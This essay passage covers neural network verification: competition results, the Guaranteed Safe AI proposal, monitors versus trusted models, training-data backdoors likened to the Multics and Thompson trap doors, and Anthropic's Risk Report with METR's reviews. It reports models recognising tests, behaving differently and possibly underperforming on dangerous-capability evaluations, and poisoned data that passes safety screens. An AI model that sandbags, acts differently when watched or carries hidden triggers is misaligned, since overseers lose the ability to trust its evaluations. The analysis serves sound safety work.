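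Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output y is their sum, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest kind of verifier carries ranges through the network instead of single values. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can only conclude that y lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. It then splits the input range in two. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first gives at most 1 and the second gives 0, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1.5.

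The leading verification programs get tighter limits by tracking sloping lines instead of plain ranges, but they still have to split cases. A network with n units that each have two cases can need up to 2ⁿ cases in total. The competition includes networks that encode logic puzzles, built so that the network has a forbidden input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. That would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

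The questions varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Does the drone remain stable? |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | Is the advice on turning acceptable in stated situations? |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Does a picture keep its label if every value in it shifts by up to 1/255? |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Do the predicted settings roughly respect the grid's limits? |
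| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Does the picture show a vehicle at the requested distance? |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Does a picture keep its label if one or more of its values change? |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved 1,982 statements and found counterexamples to the other 1,182.

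Kimi K2 has more than 7,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as the bigger of them. Even these small models had to be simplified to make them easier to verify. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component, and the models labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

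The statements are also much narrower than those proved about a kernel. Each of the 18 questions about VGGNet16 concerns small changes to one picture, so even proofs for all 18 would not cover any other picture. The seL4 theorem, by contrast, covers any request that any program could make. A few of the competition's statements cover all of a network's possible inputs, but only for networks with a handful of input variables.

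Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's picture classifiers was right about 57 per cent of unaltered pictures. A verifier could prove that it was also right about every slightly altered version for only 35 per cent of the pictures. Across six classifiers of this kind, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with over 16 minutes allowed for each.

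The verifier belongs to the trusted computing base, because the competition does not yet require a proof that a separate checker could test. The organisers marked 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They marked none from Vibecheck, which came second. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months. Its record is impressive but weak evidence of correctness, since the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round results.

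### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of proof, in which an AI system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

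The verification competition contains small examples of this scheme. Let x be the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and let f(x) be its state one step later under its controller. A network called a certificate gives each state a number V(x). The verifier has to prove two statements for every x:

If V(x) ≤ 0, then x is a permitted state.

If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts in a state where V(x) ≤ 0 therefore never leaves the permitted states, by the same kind of induction as in Bell and LaPadula's theorem. The function f is the world model, and the set of permitted states is the specification. At most six numbers describe each of these machines.

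Even here, the world model can differ from the world. In the drone example, the world model is a small network that researchers trained to imitate a drone moving in two dimensions. A proof of stability applies only to that network, so it doesn't cover effects the network leaves out, such as a gust of wind.

Critics object that nobody can write the world model or the specification for open-ended work. For a medical adviser, the world model would have to predict how a patient's body responds to a drug and whether the patient takes it. The hardware model behind the xv6 proof needed correcting after tests, even though processors come with a published standard.

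Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include only the detail that matters to the specification. Where the truth is uncertain, the model should allow for more outcomes than could really happen. This works well for a robot that must stay inside a fence, because the model can assume the worst about the robot's brakes, but it works badly for the adviser, which could never recommend a drug if it had to allow for every conceivable reaction.

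The upper limit on probability is meant for cases like this, where certainty is unattainable. If the limit is one harmful answer in a million, a service that gives ten million answers a day could give ten harmful answers a day and still meet its specification. More seriously, the figure is only as reliable as the probabilities in the world model, and nobody knows how to calculate trustworthy ones for everything patients might ask.

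AI will probably help to write the models and specifications, as supporters can point out. But an AI-written statement can easily miss its purpose, as the useless crash theorem in the xv6 project shows, and a mistaken model of medicine would be much harder to spot than that theorem.

The proposal is most convincing where engineers already have a good world model. Power engineers know the equations for the flow of electricity and the limits of each line, so a verifier can check a neural network's predicted settings against them. Dalrymple designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme around the same three parts. By late 2026 researchers had produced guarantees of this kind for a small kernel, for simple controllers and for an agent's tool calls. No general-purpose assistant had one, and for the reason the critics gave, better provers alone will not supply it.

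### When the model has to be trusted

Whether a model belongs in the trusted computing base depends on the rule being enforced. Suppose a hospital's assistant reads patients' records and suggests treatments. If the rule is that records must stay inside the hospital, a monitor can enforce it by checking every message the assistant sends, so nobody has to trust the model. The monitor can't enforce a rule that the treatment must suit the patient, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. It can't tell a correct dose from a fatal one when both are short pieces of text sent to a permitted reader. The hospital relies on the model's judgement for this, so it has to trust the model however many checks surround it.

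In this respect the model resembles a trusted subject, such as a program that decides which messages may leave a secret system. Rushby complained that nobody knew what to prove about such programs, and the problem is worse for medical advice. A doctor could approve each answer, as the officer did for the ACCAT Guard. But the assistant saves her little time if she works out each treatment herself, and if she looks only for obvious mistakes, she is trusting the model about the rest.

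The situation is different when someone can check an answer without repeating the work, as with the AI-written proofs about xv6. Factoring a large number, for example, can take an enormous calculation, but checking the factors takes one multiplication.

Many jobs fall in between, and engineers can often reduce how much judgement they have to trust. For example, an ordinary program could reject any suggested dose above a published maximum and any drug that conflicts with the patient's recorded allergies. The model might still choose the wrong drug within those limits.

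A small verified network can also screen questions before they reach the model. Ladner and colleagues describe two classifiers that could do this, one for medical queries and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Software that includes a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

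Each classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, so the competition allowed 20 seconds for each question. The proof starts from the classifier's 30 input numbers and does not cover the language model that produced them. A phrasing that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box of inputs the proof covers.

### Trap doors without source code

Someone who adds doctored examples to a model's training data can plant the equivalent of the Multics trap door, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears. Recent experiments show that such data can look harmless enough to pass a safety screen. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic expected backdoors planted this way to be "especially difficult to catch".

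The hidden behaviour is hard to find. The trigger can be any phrase, so trying phrases at random is about as hopeless as guessing the key to the Multics trap door. Inspecting the parameters does not help either, because no source text specifies what they should be. Retraining a large model, the counterpart of rebuilding Multics from clean source, is expensive, and it removes the behaviour only if the developer has found and deleted the training examples that caused it.

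Thompson's compiler also has a counterpart in AI development. Developers use existing models to write and grade training material for new ones, so a hidden behaviour could pass from one model to the next without anyone writing it down.

Schell did not mention AI in his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. Asked which research mattered most, he returned to six unsolved problems that he had listed in 2001:

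- trap doors in hardware
- trap doors and other malicious software in development tools
- covert timing channels
- covert channels in end-to-end encryption
- formal methods for matching compiled code to source code, and source code to a specification
- denial-of-service attacks

He thought the list was still reasonable, and that only hardware verification was producing valuable results. The proofs of seL4 and xv6 have addressed the problem of matching code to its specification for two small kernels. For AI models, the most pressing problem is development tools, since the tools that make a model include its training data and often other models.

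### The evidence for current models

Developers of large models offer arguments about risk in place of proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. Among other things, it claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also claims that misalignment appearing only in certain circumstances, as a trap door would, has low expected harm, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment.

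Much of the evidence comes from tests of the models' behaviour. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and behaved differently. The company acknowledged that this might happen more often than its researchers could detect, and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Like tiger teams, these tests can miss a flaw, and a model may also not show the flaw while it is being tested.

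METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

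This review was much lighter than an Orange Book evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their doubts are probably more reliable than their reassurance, because the doubts were criticisms of the company that held the veto.

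A model's limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm from it, just as the owner of a computer in 1972 could reasonably have stopped worrying if no user knew how to program. But that argument has to be made again for every new model, whereas a kernel's proof remains valid against a cleverer attacker. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive private data from the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
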